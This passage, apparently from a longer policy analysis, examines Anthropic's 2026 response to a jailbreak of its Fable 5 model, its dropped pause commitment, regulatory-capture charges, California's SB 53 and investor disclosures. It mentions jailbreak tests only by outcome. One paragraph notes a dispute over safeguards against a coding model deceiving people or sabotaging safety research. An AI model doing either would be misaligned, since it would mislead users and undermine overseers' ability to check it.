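Anthropic had given people reason to expect a quick response. It says it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before launch, and it described monitoring that would "quickly detect and shut down any successful attacks". Amazon's researchers had carried out a test, not an attack, so on that wording there was nothing to shut down. But an official who had heard these assurances could reasonably have expected Anthropic to announce a repair on 12 June, and it announced none that day.

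### Whether it contradicted its own account of the danger

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that Anthropic released a public version of such a model less than three months after saying that no existing safeguards were sufficient for one. In Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson asks why Anthropic would release Fable at all if it considers Mythos so dangerous, and why it would then fight a government that was doing what the company claimed to want.

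Anthropic considers the underlying abilities dangerous, and it released them to the public only behind what it called its strongest safeguards so far. Releasing the model this way did not contradict the earlier warning, even if the safeguards were not good enough. Anthropic had asked for a power to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law, which is very different from a letter that did not explain the threat.

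Taking a danger seriously is also consistent with judging one flaw minor. An engineer who knows that a dam could flood a town may still call a crack in its handrail cosmetic. But because a mistake could flood the town, the engineer should check carefully that the crack is only in the handrail.

Under the rule for comparing costs, with the invented figures used earlier, an 18-day withdrawal is worthwhile if the added daily chance of a $50 billion attack is above 1 in 2,000. If the company expects an attack to cost $500 billion, the threshold falls to 1 in 20,000. Dario Amodei had compared the technology's dangers to those of a nuclear bomb, so Anthropic needed stronger evidence that the bypass was harmless than a company that expected little damage.

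By 12 June Anthropic had checked that other public models could do what the report showed, but that check could not reveal what else the technique might find. The company therefore did not contradict itself, though it was more confident that day than its evidence justified.

This stricter standard depends on what a company believes, not on what it says in public. If a rival's executives privately expect the same damage, they need equally strong evidence before leaving a bypassed model online, even if they have never spoken publicly about the danger.

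### What a trusted company owes, and to whom

The claim that a trusted company owes more is strongest when people have acted on its assurances. Several groups had reason to do so with Anthropic:

- **Staff.** Semafor reported in June that most of Anthropic's fights with the White House had strengthened its safety-first reputation among the engineers it was trying to recruit. A researcher named Coxon joined in 2026 because of that reputation and later resigned, according to The State of AI. He told the Wall Street Journal that the safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving.
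- **Customers.** Some accepted 30-day retention of their data because Anthropic said it needed the data to catch jailbreaks.
- **Officials.** They reportedly did not object to the launch, though nobody has shown that the company's reputation was the reason.

A company that gains staff, customers or political goodwill by describing itself as careful owes the people it won over an honest account when something goes wrong. Anthropic's first statement fell short because it mentioned minor vulnerabilities but left out the exploit code. A company that asks for trust should also make its claims easier to check, for example by letting an outsider grade a jailbreak.

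The argument does not show that a trusted company must withdraw its model sooner. The people most at risk from an attack may never have heard of Anthropic, let alone relied on its promises. A hospital that loses its records to an attacker with a jailbroken model suffers the same harm whichever company made the model. All developers of equally dangerous models therefore owe outsiders the same protection. A company's reputation adds a duty to be honest with people who relied on it.

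A Washington technology policy expert gave Fox Business a more political explanation for the officials' reaction. The expert said that if a company leads the conversation on AI safety and then seems reluctant to address a concern, the administration will take a tough stance. That may accurately describe how officials behave, but it does not justify holding a company that has said less about safety to a lower standard.

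### Whether a stricter standard rewards silence

If officials punish a company for warning about AI, other companies will learn to say less. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reports a Financial Times analysis of official statements, social media posts and articles by Anthropic, OpenAI and their chief executives. In 2026, about 5 in every 1,000 words from Anthropic and Dario Amodei concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 from OpenAI and Sam Altman. Critics cited in the article accuse Anthropic of helping to trigger the ban.

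The word count shows that Anthropic talked about these subjects far more, but not that this caused the order. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over restrictions on its models, which would have raised its count even if it had said nothing new about danger. Amazon's report and the reported concerns about China also give officials reasons for the order that are unrelated to how often Amodei warned about AI.

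*Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned prospective investors that its position on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Companies list many unlikely risks in IPO filings, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks this is. Still, it could lead another company's lawyers to advise their chief executive not to speak publicly about safety.

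A company that stops talking about danger loses whatever advantage its reputation for safety gave it in hiring and sales. Some companies will therefore keep talking even if officials hold them to a stricter standard, but they may prefer vague assurances to specific, testable promises.

A government can avoid rewarding silence by setting the same minimum safeguards for all developers of comparable models and requiring all of them to disclose serious weaknesses. It can then penalise false statements without penalising warnings. A standard based on reputation might get the duties backwards by requiring less of the developer of Grok 4.5, whose safeguards FAR.AI's testers broke cheaply, than of Anthropic.

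### The charge that the warnings are marketing

Sacks has also accused Anthropic of exaggerating the danger. In October 2025 he attacked Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, for a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). He meant that Anthropic was using fear to win strict rules that it could easily follow but smaller competitors and open-source developers could not. He repeated the charge in August 2026, two months after accusing the company of taking a jailbreak too lightly.

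Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the largest developers and give smaller ones an advantage. Kahn (2026) notes in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI,’* that many of the rules the company has supported exempt developers with low revenue or low spending on training, or apply only to the most advanced models. Amodei also denied that warnings from AI leaders were the main cause of the public's hostility to AI, which he called "a crisis of trust" that companies could not cure with "a glitzy marketing campaign".

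The exemptions, which anyone can check in the text of the laws, are good evidence against the claim that Anthropic wants to shut out start-ups. They are weaker evidence about its intentions toward rivals of its own size. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October also fits the capture theory poorly, because it would make it hard for the government to suspend anyone's model. A company trying to burden its competitors with strict rules would be unlikely to want that.

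#### Whether Anthropic believes its warnings

Albergotti, who has covered the industry for years, judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". Thompson also thinks Anthropic's leaders are sincere, but he finds this less reassuring. He thinks their sincere belief that they are the only people sufficiently worried about AI lets them justify policies that also happen to be good for business. His example is the customer data that Anthropic keeps for safety reasons, which would be extremely valuable if the company decided to train on it.

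A sincere belief can still be biased, and a company's sacrifices are only partial evidence against bias. A company interested only in sales might have signed the Pentagon contract that Anthropic refused. But the refusal also helped Anthropic recruit, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic lost on balance.

A critic can accept that Anthropic's staff are sincere and still accuse the company of hypocrisy. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety whom Albergotti quotes, argues that the company makes dangerous AI development look acceptable by taking part in it while describing safety as a solvable problem. If he is right, keeping one model offline for a few weeks would make little difference, because he objects to building such models at all.

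#### Whether both charges can be true

Each charge undermines the other as a claim about risk. If Anthropic exaggerated what Mythos-class models can do, the Fable 5 bypass was less dangerous than officials feared, which weakens the case for withdrawal. If the danger was as great as Anthropic said, its warnings were informative, even if they also attracted customers. Officials who cite Amodei's comparison with a nuclear bomb as a reason for the order cannot consistently dismiss such statements as sales talk.

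Both charges could still be right about Anthropic's motives. A company might play up danger to win recruits and influence, and play down a flaw to keep a product on sale. If Anthropic did this, people should give less weight to both its warnings and its reassurances, and ask someone else to test the model. But those motives would not make the bypass more dangerous, so they could not justify taking Fable 5 offline.

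### Whether safety claims predict conduct

The best-documented test of Anthropic's reliability is its decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause. Zvi Mowshowitz collected reactions from staff and critics in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to a mast". Evan Hubinger, a senior employee, had once rebuked a critic who said the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, replying that the conditions were "very clear".

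When Anthropic dropped the promise, a member of its board defended the more flexible policy as better than binding the company in advance, according to Semafor. The earlier policy had always allowed revisions, so Anthropic did not break its terms. But staff had presented it as much firmer, and some outsiders had believed them. Hubinger's defence is that he had described the policy's limits without saying they would never change.

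Some critics did not want Anthropic to keep the promise. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and the company was right to abandon it, but that people should hold the company to account for having made the promise. Sam Bowman, who works at Anthropic, said the company had misjudged how much progress there would be on policy and coordination by 2026. Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word, because silently breaking a commitment does more damage to trust.

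Several commentators connect the change to money. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* notes that the company was worth $4 billion when it had an early form of the promise and $380 billion when it dropped the promise. The article does not claim that one caused the other. Anthropic's value grew so fast that almost any decision in 2026 would coincide with a much higher valuation than a decision in 2023. But a rising valuation makes a pause more expensive, which is a reason to expect commercial pressure on any promise of this kind.

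Outside grades of Anthropic's risk management had been falling before February. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, SaferAI, which assesses developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later. SaferAI said it made the first cut because Anthropic had replaced measurable thresholds with vaguer ones. Like other grades of safety frameworks, these scores largely measure what a company has written rather than what it does.

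Anthropic has also kept some difficult commitments. It put its ASL-3 safeguards in place, and it refused the Pentagon's terms when giving way would have been easier. Drawing on this record, Mowshowitz has more confidence in a company that takes a stand now than in one that says it will take a particular stand later. The events of June fit that distinction only loosely, because Anthropic had made no specific promise about a cyber jailbreak.

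How much a company talks about danger is also a poor guide to how well it protects its models. In the Financial Times analysis, OpenAI mentioned risk, regulation and restrictions about one-eighth as often as Anthropic, yet both companies' models withstood FAR.AI's tests in July. Two companies are too few to establish a general rule, but an official would learn far more about a safeguard's strength from such a test than from either company's speeches.

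### When a safety claim has legal force

US consumer-protection law prohibits deception but does not require a company to live up to its image. Under the Federal Trade Commission's long-standing test, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. A specific claim is easier to challenge than a general one like "safety-first" because it gives a regulator more to measure. If a developer advertised that its classifier blocked a technique in 99% of cases, for example, a regulator could compare that figure with tests showing that it blocked 60%.

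Anthropic told customers at launch that jailbreaks were likely, so in such a case they would struggle to show that they were misled just because one existed. A customer might have a better case if the company claimed to have fixed a jailbreak that it knew still worked. Nobody has shown that Anthropic did this with Fable 5.

#### California's ban on false statements

California's law, SB 53, is more specific. It prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, how they manage those risks, or whether they comply with their own published frameworks, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Lawmakers weakened the ban before passing it. They exempted statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.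 Anthropic supported the bill.

Regulatory Oversight (2025) explains that the penalty applies to each violation and that the state's attorney general enforces it. One violation would still cost a large developer very little. According to a Bloomberg report relayed by Kahn, Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $65 billion by August 2026, which is about $1 million every eight minutes. An official finding that it had misled the public could do far more damage than the fine, especially to a company that markets itself as trustworthy.

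In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, made the first known accusation under California's AI safety law. It said OpenAI had broken its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that this rating required extra safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

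OpenAI replied that its framework required those safeguards only for a model that could also work independently over long periods, and that it believed this model could not. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the text did not look ambiguous to him. OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure that kind of independence and relied on substitute tests. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

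Whoever was right, the dispute shows how a developer can benefit from vague writing under the good-faith exemption. A developer that promises to respond "appropriately" can defend almost any response as a reasonable reading of its own policy. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, but it does not require the framework to be precise.

The ban would probably not have applied to Anthropic's statement of 12 June, even though the statement was incomplete. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the flaws in Amazon's report fell far short of that. Anthropic could also have argued that it honestly and reasonably believed the bypass was minor. But enforcement may become more active. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Attorney General Rob Bonta planned to hire an AI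 expert and "investigative technologists" to enforce the state's AI laws.

#### When a mission becomes a duty

A company's stated purpose can also have legal force if it is part of the company's legal structure. In September 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware warned OpenAI's board after several young people who used ChatGPT had died. They wrote that OpenAI's "charitable mission" required it to ensure safe deployment and that their offices would enforce this, according to MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025). They had more power than a slogan would have given them because a charity controlled OpenAI and they were reviewing its plan to become a for-profit company.

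Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and with its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. An ordinary corporation has no such obligation, so in this limited sense Anthropic has accepted a wider duty than some of its rivals.

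The duty would have been hard to enforce against Anthropic in June. Directors have wide discretion in striking the balance, and a board could honestly have concluded that keeping Fable 5 available served defenders and the public. Under Delaware law, only stockholders with a minimum holding can sue to enforce the balance, so a cyberattack victim could not enforce it without owning enough shares.

#### What investors must be told

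Anthropic's statements carry more legal weight now than they did in June because the company has since gone public. It listed its shares in November 2026 after raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). US securities law makes a company liable for materially false or misleading statements in its prospectus, the document that describes a share offering to investors, and prohibits fraudulent statements to the market afterwards.

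In September, after a researcher left Anthropic with a warning that the leading labs were "gambling with our lives", Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) asked how the company would describe existential risk to shareholders. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

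That disclosure is weak evidence that Anthropic means what it says about danger, because listing a risk protects a company from lawsuits whether or not its executives worry about it. Anthropic's description of its own conduct is more revealing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. By his reading, Anthropic would not slow development much unless the whole industry did. If the warnings were simply a sales pitch, Anthropic apparently did not aim them at investors.

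Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic told investors much about the risks to them but told the public very little about the risks to everyone else. He proposes a second prospectus for the public. There would be a similar gap in legal protection if Anthropic knowingly played down a serious jailbreak today. Shareholders who lost money when the truth came out could sue under securities law, but a hospital hacked using that jailbreak would need another legal basis for its claim.
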